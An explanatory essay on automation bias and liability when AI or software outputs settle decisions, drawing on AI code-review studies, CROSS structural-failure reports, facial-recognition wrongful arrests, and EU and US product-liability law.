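Several AIs together can catch many errors if they make different mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which could take an engineer a long time to work through. Results for software are lower. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), code-review agents built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found 46 and 49 per cent of the high-severity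 defects, though newer models are available.

Asking an AI checker to propose a correction may be worthwhile, although an earlier study found that this made models reject far more correct programs. Farrag (2026) repeated the test in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* With the benchmark's mislabelled programs corrected, false rejections rose only from 3.7 to 5.9 per cent. For 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, asking for corrections would therefore add about two false rejections and produce about nine corrections that pass the program's tests. A structural engineer could similarly ask for the beam size that would pass, then check that size in conventional software.

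A firm also has to decide what to tell the second AI about the first. When Lijo understated a drafting model's error rate, his AI reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. He calculates that this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and led to an average of 135 minutes of repairs. He also cites research on code review in which removing misleading background information restored an AI reviewer's ability to find faults, but warning the reviewer about the information did not. An engineer who wants a second AI's opinion on the beam should therefore give it the span, loads, section and restraints, and leave out the word "compliant".

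## Does advice turn into the decision in practice?

Nobody in those experiments was approving a real building or arrest. Engineers and police officers might be more careful at work, where they have supervisors, careers and other people's safety to think about. Safety reports, arrest files and court rulings show several ways a tool's output has settled a decision that a person was supposed to make. These records are a poor guide to how often this happens, because many of them exist only because something went wrong.

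### Walls and slabs that passed in the software

CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) is a scheme for people in construction to report safety problems in confidence. It publishes anonymised versions of their reports with comments from an expert panel.

Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1210 & 1228* includes one of these reports, in which a surveyor asked a chartered engineer to check the design of 1.2-metre retaining walls on a client's land. The designer was not a qualified civil or structural engineer and had relied solely on a computer program. The program had produced more than 40 pages of output, but the designer had miscalculated the bending moment and had not shown that the walls would stay upright. The chartered engineer concluded that they could overturn and would need to be demolished. The project also had a "checking designer", who had no connection with either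 of the two professional institutions the engineer contacted.

CROSS's panel thought the 40 pages suggested a preference for quantity over quality. An engineer can see the main danger from a one-line calculation. Soil pressure grows with depth, so the bending moment at the base of the wall is roughly Kγh³/6, where h is the height of the soil, γ is its weight per cubic metre and K is the ratio of sideways to vertical pressure. Raising the soil from 1.1 to 1.2 metres multiplies the moment by (1.2/1.1)³, or about 1.3, which matches the 30 per cent increase the panel mentions.

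The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Design risk management* describes report 989, in which a client's technical acceptance authority thought the design for a 1.8-metre brick retaining wall with a parapet looked too slender. The designer replied that the software gave a safety factor of over two against overturning and sliding, and that the code checks were satisfactory. In fact, the designer had entered some of the inputs wrongly.

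Livesey, in *Safety Report Examples*, shows that the designer had modelled the wall as a panel 4.5 metres long, fully fixed on three sides. But the submitted design had movement joints every 4.5 metres, which let neighbouring lengths of wall move separately and so can't hold the sides of a panel rigid. The real wall would have behaved more like a cantilever, fixed only at the base.

A rough hand check with ordinary soil (γ = 18 kN/m³ and K = 1/3) gives a moment of about 5.8 kNm per metre of length at the base of a cantilever wall. This moment produces a tension of about 0.7 N/mm² in brickwork 215 mm thick, well above what designers normally allow in unreinforced brickwork. The acceptance authority reached much the same conclusion by looking at the drawing.

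Other CROSS reports describe mistakes that got further. Two concern transfer slabs, which carry walls or columns that don't line up with the supports below. *What we're learning from CROSS* (Livesey, 2025) describes a designer who saved time by modelling masonry walls as slim concrete ones, which the software treated as stiff beams. The builders put in less than half the reinforcement the slab needed. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports* adds two cases from 2016 and 2017.

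| Error | How it came to light | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Brick wall modelled with the wrong supports | The acceptance authority thought it looked slender | Approval |
| Transfer slab designed for loads that were too low | A peer review compared them with a hand calculation | Peer review |
| Repeated calculation error caused by a software flaw | A building control officer noticed the pattern | Approval |
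| Transfer slab with under half its reinforcement | The slab cracked | After construction |
| Columns missing from drawings of an eight-storey building | Nobody noticed before building work began | Construction |

The first three cases support the view that a competent approver can catch a tool's errors. In each, somebody had a reason to doubt the output that was independent of the designer's model. The cracked slab lacked this protection because nobody had done a basic hand calculation or independently reviewed the model.

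An engineer can also enter everything correctly and still get a wrong answer. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (April 2026) describes a steel section with wrong data in a program's own database. CROSS uses the case to argue for varied quality assurance, since repeating the same kind of check could repeat the error.

All of these cases involve conventional software, and none depended on a vendor's declaration. But the Institution of Structural Engineers lists creating finite-element models and designing structural elements among the uses of AI, so an AI assistant could now make the choices about supports that went wrong in the brick wall case. It could also produce 40 convincing pages for someone who doesn't understand retaining walls. The CROSS reports make such failures plausible with AI, but can't show how common they are.

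### Face recognition as an investigative lead

Policing has much better records of people acting on an AI's output. An officer submits an image of an unknown suspect, and facial recognition software searches a database for similar faces and returns a list of candidates. Police departments generally call these results investigative leads in their policies, and the International Association of Chiefs of Police describes a result as "a strong clue, and nothing more". The software's role is therefore advisory, and the decision to arrest corresponds to final approval.

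The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) follows one case from lead to arrest. Two men had beaten a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St. Louis. Detective Matthew Shute studied video of the attack, canvassed homeless shelters and repeatedly called Feldman, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of it. Months later, Shute ran a still of one attacker through face-recognition software, although a hood and a surgical mask hid much of the man's face. The software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's.

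Detectives then showed Feldman photographs of six men. He leaned towards someone else, but a detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. In court, Shute agreed that this was not a reliable way to identify someone. Gatlin needed more than two years to clear his name.

The Washington Post also identified 75 departments that use the technology, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records from 17 lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15, across 12 states, had arrested people the software identified despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the departments' own policies.

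Fifteen of 23 departments, or 65 per cent, relied on a match alone at least once, but another 17 had records too thin to tell. Among all 40 that shared records, the share is between 38 per cent, if none of the 17 did the same, and 80 per cent, if all of them did. These are percentages of departments, not arrests, so a department that relied on a match alone once counts the same as one that did so every week.

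*Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) lists police failures in eight known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face-recognition match. Police failed to check alibis in six cases, did not collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Mostly, officers skipped ordinary police work once they had a name, much as an engineer might skip a buckling check after reading "compliant". By June 2026, the number of known wrongful arrests had risen to over a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

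A better algorithm would not have prevented all eight arrests. Jason Vernau spent three days in custody in Miami over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified him in the bank's video, but he was there to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500. A bank investigator had given police the wrong clip, and they treated the match as evidence of his guilt without ever checking the time of his transaction.

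### The ruling in Osorio's case

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio continue a lawsuit over his arrest for cheque fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio accuses Florence detective Ryan Kilmer of relying solely on a face-recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque.

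Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He thus treated corroboration as a constitutional requirement as well as a matter of department policy. He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which can shield officials from lawsuits. The ruling doesn't establish what Kilmer did, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

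The Washington Post had already found four cases in Florence in which police arrested people without independent corroboration of a match. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and three cases were pending. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended officers' use of "common sense and available methods". By that standard, an officer could corroborate a match by comparing two photographs and seeing the same man, even though the software searches for lookalikes and people are not very good at telling unfamiliar lookalikes apart.

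Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A warrant requires a second person to approve the arrest, but that person can't question evidence they don't know about. Police have often not disclosed that they used face recognition. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) describes a Louisiana affidavit in which a detective attributed a name to "a credible source" when it had come from face-recognition software. In Coral Springs, Florida, each search result came with an instruction to officers not to document the lead.

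The building department could be in the same position. It receives a sealed drawing and perhaps a tidy calculation. NSPE's ethics board sees no general duty to tell clients about AI use unless the contract requires it. If the engineer relied on the assistant and the city relies on the engineer's seal, both approvals depend on the same unverified answer.

Sometimes each person assumes someone else will do the checking. A trained examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of possible matches, and Detroit police wrongly arrested him partly because of that finding. The state police said afterwards that they provide leads and rely on investigators to corroborate them.

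### Vendor notices and police policies

Most recorded breaches are of police policies. The deployer sets these policies, so they are closer to an engineering firm's internal rules than to an out-of-scope declaration. In fewer cases, police went against something the vendor had written.

| Author of the statement | What it requires | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI (vendor) | Further research to verify an identity | Louisiana police got an arrest warrant using only a search result |
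| Clearview AI (vendor) | No use of results as evidence in court | Cleveland police used a result to get a search warrant |
| St. Louis (deployer) | No decision based solely on a result | Detectives added only an identification that they had prompted |
| Florence police (deployer) | Use of results as leads only | Osorio alleges that the detective relied on the match alone |
| Detroit police (deployer) | Further investigation of any match | Officers went straight from a match to a photo line-up |

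The Louisiana case is a fairly clear failure of a vendor's notice. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, reports that the police agency had signed a contract acknowledging that officers "must conduct further research" to verify identities. They arrested Randal Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, and he spent nearly a week in jail. The detective may never have seen the condition in the contract.

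ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology* explains that Cleveland police sent video footage to a state intelligence group, which ran the search using Clearview. A result can easily lose its warnings when one organisation passes it to another. The same could happen in an engineering office if a junior engineer copies an AI assistant's verdict into a calculation sheet and the signing engineer sees only the sheet.

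The search turned up what police say is the murder weapon. Slashdot's *Police Use of AI Facial Recognition Results In Murder Case Being Tossed* reports that a judge excluded it after defence lawyers argued that the warrant application was misleading and relied on inadmissible evidence, and that the ruling went to appeal. The police used the facial recognition result despite the vendor's notice, but defence lawyers could cite such a notice afterwards.

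Officers have more reason to obey their own department than a software company, because the department can discipline them. If they still ignore the department's policies, a vendor's notice alone seems unlikely to be more effective.

### When officers follow the warning

Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that police can follow the warning and still arrest the wrong person. The usual warning is to investigate further, so an officer puts the matched man in a photo line-up with five other people, and the witness picks him. The police now appear to have two pieces of evidence. But the software chose the man because he resembles the culprit, so a witness who remembers the culprit's face is quite likely to pick him even if he is innocent.

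Some invented numbers show how much weaker the second piece of evidence becomes. Suppose a witness picks the culprit 60 per cent of the time when he is in the line-up. If the suspect is innocent and police found him through an anonymous tip, the witness picks him 10 per cent of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If police found him by searching for lookalikes, the witness might pick an innocent suspect 50 per cent of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Starting from even odds, a pick raises the probability of guilt to 86 per cent after the tip but only 55 per cent after the search.

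A larger database makes this worse. St. Louis has more than 250,000 mug shots. If one innocent person in 100,000 looked enough like the attacker to fool a witness, the database would contain two or three such people on average. The software would be good at finding them, and the real attacker might not be in the database.

Detroit's police chief has acknowledged that going straight from a match to a line-up can taint the line-up. In a settlement with Williams, the city agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek an arrest warrant for someone the software has identified. This requirement is more useful than "further investigation" because a line-up built around the match should no longer be enough to seek a warrant.

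Police can also use a match to dismiss evidence that contradicts it. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon alleges that Florida police let an AI system "stand in for an investigation" into an attempt to lure a child from a McDonald's. He had told them he was more than 300 miles away, and CBS News reports that the match was the key evidence police used against his alibi. The designer of the brick wall similarly answered a doubt about the wall with the safety factor from the same faulty model.

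Wessler concludes that police access must be strictly limited, and that strong bans are the best way to limit it. His evidence doesn't fully support this, because his cases are all known failures and can't show how many wrongful arrests the warnings prevented. They do show that "do more checking" is a poor instruction when the tool's answer has shaped the check.

### Whether an engineer's second check is independent

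Suppose an assistant wrongly calls 20 beams compliant, five because of arithmetic errors and 15 because of wrong supports, wrong loads or missing checks. An engineer who recalculates every line using the assistant's assumptions can find at most the five arithmetic errors. For the other 15 beams, the file will contain two matching calculations, which will look more convincing to the next reader than the assistant's answer alone.

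Two calculations can also share an error if nobody notices that they rely on the same input. The bending stress in a beam is M/W, where M is the bending moment and W is the section modulus, which depends on the shape of the steel. If a program's database overstated W by 20 per cent, the calculated stress would be about 17 per cent too low. An engineer who did the calculation by hand but copied W from the program would get the same wrong answer. Looking up W in the steel manufacturer's tables would expose the mistake.

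Design software can also create something like the lookalike problem, in which showing a witness the closest lookalike does little to reveal a false match. Suppose an assistant tries 500 arrangements of beams and returns the lightest one that passes its checks. If those checks leave out lateral-torsional buckling, the search will tend to favour deep, narrow beams, which are efficient in bending but prone to twisting sideways. The returned design is therefore more likely to have a buckling problem than one an engineer picked without the search, and repeating the assistant's checks would not reveal it.

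Engineers do have a big advantage over police here. The detectives' prompting may have permanently changed Feldman's memory, which was poor to begin with, but suggesting a number doesn't change the span of a beam. A second engineer can go back to the drawings and recalculate the loads, as long as nobody provides the assistant's model as the starting point. The peer reviewers of the transfer slab did this when they compared the software's loads with a conventional hand calculation.

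### How use spreads from advice to approval

A firm is more likely to come to let an assistant approve beams through a series of small steps, each of which seems reasonable at the time, than through a single decision. The police and CROSS cases illustrate several of these steps, but they come from different organisations, so the sequence is a reconstruction.

Users often start to treat a tool's advice as the decision after the tool has worked well. Face-recognition software performs nearly perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs, and police credit it with helping to solve difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Investigators of that attack also collected phone-location data and social media posts, but an officer could easily remember that the software worked and forget the other evidence. Users may then give the software more difficult inputs.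 The user manual for the St. Louis system called for high-quality images, but the detectives in Gatlin's case submitted an image of a barely recognisable face.

The same could happen at an engineering firm that bought an assistant to find clauses in the building code. The assistant's record on clause lookups is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions about beams, but engineers who have come to trust it may rely on it for both.

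Pressure to finish work makes it tempting to use a tool beyond its stated scope. The designer of the cracked transfer slab simplified the model to save time. The detectives in Gatlin's case had gone months without a suspect, and the judge who excluded the identification thought one of them had been overzealous in trying to solve the crime. There is less direct evidence that workload caused the misuse. Wessler mentions incentives to close cases quickly, but also lists poor training, racism, trust in computers and a lack of consequences, and says that nobody knows which of these explains why warnings fail.

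The tool may eventually become the only method available. The designer of the 1.2-metre retaining walls did not know how to design one without the program, so could not tell that its output was wrong. A competent firm could end up in a similar position if it stops paying for hand calculations and its graduates never learn to do them. It would then lack the skill and the budget to follow an instruction to check the output independently.

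Vendors can remove another step by adding functions that carry out tasks, as Graitec has done with an assistant that creates beams and supports. A list of similar faces has no effect until someone acts on it, but an assistant that sizes the beam, fills in the calculation sheet and prepares the permit application leaves the engineer with little to do except accept. To check the work, the engineer would have to hold up an otherwise finished process.

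Banning the tool doesn't always stop this. Vermont and at least 21 cities and counties prohibit police use of face recognition, but The Washington Post found that officers in Austin and San Francisco had covertly asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. Austin has since outlawed the practice. Staff at an engineering firm that blocks an assistant on its own computers may likewise enter the beam's details into a chatbot on their phones.

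### What the records leave out

Users could very commonly check a tool's output before acting on it and still leave almost no record of having done so. An officer who receives a match, confirms the person's alibi and drops the lead produces no arrest and no lawsuit. An engineer who reads "compliant", does the full calculation and finds that the beam is too small just chooses a bigger beam. Livesey, who runs CROSS's operations, says that the vast majority of structures are designed and built safely, even though CROSS has published more than 1,000 reports of safety problems in 20 years.

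Miami police ran 2,500 searches over four years, according to The Washington Post, and the related investigations produced at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions. That is about one arrest for every 13 searches, so officers did not arrest someone every time they used the software. But some searches may have returned no useful candidate, and officers sometimes used the software to find the social media accounts of people they had already identified, so we can't tell from these figures how often officers received a plausible match and then properly checked it.

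A conviction doesn't prove that a face recognition match was correct either. Francisco Arteaga, whom New Jersey police identified with the help of face recognition, pleaded guilty to robbery after four years in jail awaiting trial. He says he is innocent and took the plea to get home to his children.

Misuse can also stay hidden. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested in Miami learned that police had used the technology, and someone who doesn't know about a match can't challenge it. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches would therefore give a meaningless error rate, because nobody knows how many wrongful arrests went uncounted. Similarly, an undersized floor beam may stand for decades without anyone finding out that an assistant approved it.

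At least 15 of the 75 departments the Washington Post identified, or one in five, arrested somebody on an uncorroborated match. The true share may be higher, because some departments withheld their records or kept poor ones. Engineering has no similar minimum rate, because CROSS receives reports of unsafe designs but no count of the designs that engineers approved using the same software.

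## Who is liable when a tool is used outside its declared scope?

If an AI assistant wrongly calls a beam compliant and the beam injures someone, a court has to decide who pays. Those who think the engineer's duty is enough would hold the engineer liable. Critics of disclaimers would also hold the vendor liable, because it could foresee that engineers would rely on the answer. Assurance engineers would ask who gave the tool a task that nobody had tested it for.

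A vendor's out-of-scope declaration can determine which regulations apply to the tool, serve as evidence of what the vendor and the engineer knew, and shift costs between the vendor and its customer. It does little to stop an injured third party from suing the engineer.

### Whether a design assistant is high-risk in the EU

Most of the relevant duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that product needs a third-party assessment. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components for running road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

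An assistant that answers questions about a floor beam probably falls outside both categories. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Annex I list as exhaustive, and it covers lifts, pressure equipment and cableways but not office buildings. A safety component must also be part of the product or intended to be part of it, and a design assistant stays on the engineer's computer. An AI that helped an engineer choose a lift cable therefore probably would not be high-risk, although one that stops the lift when the cable frays could be.

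Annex III covers the operation of infrastructure, not its design. In its draft examples, the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service for the Act, classifies an AI that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as a safety component because it helps prevent a collapse. The Service Desk classifies an AI that warns electricity grid operators of likely outages as not high-risk, because the system is one precaution among several and a false warning causes no outage.

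That reasoning works better for false alarms than for omissions. If the system fails to warn of an outage, an operator who has come to rely on it may not look for one. In another example, wrong forecasts could mislead the people running the grid and affect its stability, but the system still isn't high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm. Having a person between the tool and the harm can thus help keep the tool out of the high-risk class, and the Act's rule on over-reliance applies only to tools in that class.

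*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, clarified what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose, which the vendor determines, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety also qualifies, whatever the vendor intended. The Commission's draft, which predates the amendment, gives the example of an AI that makes a gas appliance more efficient. It could be a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

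The amendment sets new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Separate rules cover machinery and systems for public authorities.

An engineering firm that uses a beam assistant does have one duty under the Act. Like every deployer, it must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but the Act has made clear since July that it doesn't have to guarantee a particular level. A firm could reasonably start by showing its engineers the assistant's card.

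### What the AI Act does with a declaration

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor can't keep a tool out of the high-risk class by excluding a use in the terms of service if its examples or product positioning promote that use. If a vendor presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them. The guidelines are not binding, but they give vendors a reason to keep their marketing consistent with their documentation.

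Suppose a vendor sells a water company an AI that monitors pressure in its pipes, which the draft examples treat as a safety component. The instructions exclude its use while engineers are flushing the pipes. Once the high-risk rules apply, that exclusion has several consequences:

- Article 9 requires the vendor to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so it can't ignore what happens if the company leaves the AI running during flushing.
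- Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could create such risks.
- Article 14 requires human oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks, again including those from foreseeable misuse.
- Article 26 requires the company to take measures to follow the instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

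The last of these makes respecting a vendor's declaration a legal duty. The water company could break the law by ignoring the exclusion even if nobody got hurt. The engineer with the beam assistant has no such duty, because the assistant isn't high-risk. If a vendor successfully excludes every high-risk use, this rule doesn't require its customers to follow the exclusion.

Article 25 covers customers who give a tool a new purpose. Suppose a city connects a general-purpose assistant to cameras to spot overloaded lorries on a weak bridge. If this makes the system high-risk, the city becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. This part of the Act is closest to the assurance engineers' view, because whoever gives the tool the new task must show that it meets the requirements.

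The original vendor normally has to help the new provider, which according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* includes disclosing "known limitations and failure modes" and giving access for testing. But a vendor that has clearly ruled out such a conversion doesn't have to do any of this, so the city may have to discover a fault that the vendor already knows about. The exemption is understandable, since a vendor can't support every use that customers invent, but it lets vendors withhold safety information from the people who most need it.

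It isn't clear how far a customer must go to change a tool's purpose. One employee asking an excluded question looks more like misuse, while a written office procedure that requires the question looks more like a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be particularly hard to identify.

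### Why the rule on automation bias is hard to enforce

Article 14 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 14*) requires vendors to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. They argue that it will be hard to enforce.

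Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias. An operator who accepted a wrong recommendation may have relied on it too much, or checked it carefully and still made a mistake. Recreating the decision as an experiment would be slow and expensive. A court would also need to know what the unbiased decision would have been, which is often disputed in fields such as hiring.

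The duty also falls only on the vendor, although the deployer can reduce the bias too. The vendor controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty, though the article doesn't mention automation bias. They also warn that vendors may treat their own duty as a requirement to display a notice, which the experiments on warnings suggest would achieve little.

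The best reply is that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a regulator could examine how people work instead of what they were thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that experts review records such as the times of decisions. Suppose the logs show that someone approved 40 recommendations in half an hour, an average of 45 seconds each, when a proper check takes 20 minutes. An expert could conclude that the oversight was ineffective without knowing what that person was "aware" of.

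The right answer is also easier to establish in much of engineering. A second engineer can calculate whether a beam is strong enough, and planted errors would show how often reviewers miss a fault, so a regulator wouldn't have to depend on a single decision. Neither method helps much where experts disagree, and a reviewer could get around a check on review time by leaving a window open for 20 minutes.

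Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research on automation bias. The requirements could then improve as researchers learn what works, though companies would have to keep up with the research.

Article 14 does contain one rule that would be fairly easy to check. Nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police where it would be disproportionate, even though wrongful arrests by police best illustrate the need for it.

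EU data protection law has a more direct test of how much a person contributed to a decision, which an engineer's seal can't show. In its SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even if a person has the formal power to decide. The test concerns decisions about people, so it wouldn't apply to the approval of a beam.

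### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act provides for fines, but an injured person needs a different law to get compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries and certain property damage caused by defective products, without proof of negligence. It expressly covers software, except free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

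Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use as well as its presentation and instructions, including any out-of-scope declaration. Under the recitals, which guide the directive's interpretation, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as when a machine user loses concentration. A warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe, according to the same recitals.

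An engineer who stops checking after forty correct answers is a little like that machine user. But a vendor could argue that a licensed engineer acts unreasonably by skipping a check the profession requires. The directive is too new for courts to have settled this.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. An out-of-scope declaration therefore doesn't waive that person's claims, though it can count as evidence of how safe people should have expected the product to be.

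The directive doesn't cover a firm's cost of replacing an undersized beam, or damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Claims generally expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product restarts the period, but without one, the claim against the vendor could expire before an undersized beam hurts anyone.

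The vendor might also argue that its assistant supplied information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held that containing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An injured person could reply that an assistant, unlike a printed article, is software that processes the user's own inputs. That seems the stronger argument now that the directive expressly covers software, but an assistant's verdict on a beam is also advice.

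### Negligence, warnings and misuse in the United States

US liability law varies by state. An injured person can usually sue the engineer for negligence, and must show that the engineer took less care than a reasonably competent engineer would have and that this caused the injury. Professional discipline is a separate process and doesn't compensate anyone.

The outcome of a claim against the vendor is harder to predict. Many courts draw on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute. The 1965 version lets a seller assume that people will read and heed a warning, so a product that is safe when users follow the warning isn't defective. Under the 1998 version, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

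A court following the older approach might treat the assistant's card as a nearly complete defence for the vendor. A court following the newer one would ask whether the vendor could reasonably have built a safer assistant, such as one that withheld the word "compliant". There is evidence that many people don't read such documents or don't act on them, which is a good reason to prefer the newer approach.

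The injured person could also claim that the vendor's warning was inadequate because the declaration was vague or the engineer was unlikely to see it. The vendor could reply that a licensed engineer already knew the beam needed checking. Many states limit a vendor's duty to warn sophisticated users about dangers they should know.

Misuse is usually a stronger defence when the vendor could not have foreseen it. In many states, foreseeable misuse instead affects how the court divides responsibility. A vendor that declares compliance decisions out of scope shows that it thought somebody might use the tool for them, so the warning that supports its defence also suggests that the misuse was foreseeable.

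US courts have not settled whether software is a product. They have treated aeronautical charts as products, but in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as one after readers became seriously ill. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. If a court decides that a beam assistant isn't a product, an injured person may still be able to sue its vendor for negligence.

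Licence disclaimers work better against the customer than against third parties. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000), a contractor used Timberline's software to prepare a construction bid, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Washington's Supreme Court enforced a licence term that limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software. However, the contractor had lost only money and had accepted the licence, which someone walking past a building has not done.

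### One injury under both systems

Suppose an engineer asks an AI assistant about a beam that supports a brick façade. The assistant's card excludes compliance decisions, but the engineer makes no other check. The beam twists sideways, and falling bricks seriously injure a passer-by. A court sets the damages at 1,000,000, in euros or dollars. The engineer's firm bought the assistant in 2027, after the new directive took effect.

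The passer-by has a strong negligence claim against the engineer or firm in either system, and the card makes it stronger. The vendor stated that the tool was not for this decision, so the engineer can't easily argue that relying on it alone was reasonable. An engineer who never opened the card is in much the same position, since the beam needed a proper check anyway. The steel manufacturer is unlikely to be liable, because it supplied the beam the engineer specified.

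| Question | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant a product? | Software is, though the vendor may argue that its answer is information | Unsettled |
| Does the card protect the vendor? | It is one factor and can't make a defective product safe by itself | It may defeat the claim in some states |
| Does the engineer's negligence help the vendor? | It doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the passer-by | It may reduce the vendor's share or break the chain of causation |
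| Does the licence bind the passer-by? | No | Generally no |

The EU rules also make a defect easier to prove. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the vendor refuses. It must also presume one if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements could trigger this presumption, but the beam assistant probably isn't subject to them. The passer-by might instead have to show that the assistant was probably defective and that the defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

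The passer-by still has to prove that the vendor's product caused the injury. A vendor in either system will argue that the engineer made an independent decision. That argument is weaker here than usual, because the engineer made no other checks.

How much each party pays depends on who has money. Suppose the court assigns 80 per cent of the responsibility to the firm and 20 per cent to the vendor, but the firm and its insurer can pay only 500,000.

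| Outcome | Firm pays | Vendor pays | Passer-by receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, with the vendor liable | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| US state where each party pays only its own share | 500,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| Either system, with the vendor not liable | 500,000 | 0 | 500,000 |

In the EU case, the passer-by can collect the full amount from the vendor, which can then try to recover the firm's share. Some US states also allow an injured person to collect everything from one liable party. The declaration matters most to the passer-by when the firm can't pay, because if the declaration defeats the claim against the vendor, nobody covers whatever the firm can't pay.

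### How records change the engineer's position

Naser (2026), an engineering academic, argues in *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering* that an engineer's liability depends heavily on whether the project file shows professional control. The paper presents pairs of invented projects with identical designs.

In the first pair, both engineers use machine learning to size steel connections. One records hand calculations, the model's limits and the reason for every change to its recommendations. The other copies results from a vendor's website, spot-checks a few and attaches the vendor's disclaimer. Naser expects courts to judge the first engineer's work as a professional service, under negligence law. The second engineer could face product liability claims, which do not require proof of negligence, and accusations of plan-stamping.

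Naser cites no cases for this, and US courts generally treat an engineer's design as a service even when the design is poor. The first engineer also did far more checking than the second, so the comparison doesn't show that better records would have protected the second engineer. A file that accurately described the beam assistant as the only check would mainly help the passer-by.

In the second pair, one engineer tells the owner and the building authority about the machine learning and its limits, and the other refers only to "advanced analysis methods". Eighteen months later, the owner has converted part of the building to high-density storage, and a moderate wind cracks some partitions. The structure is safe, but the owner of the second building claims they would have made different decisions about monitoring or strengthening if they had known about the method.

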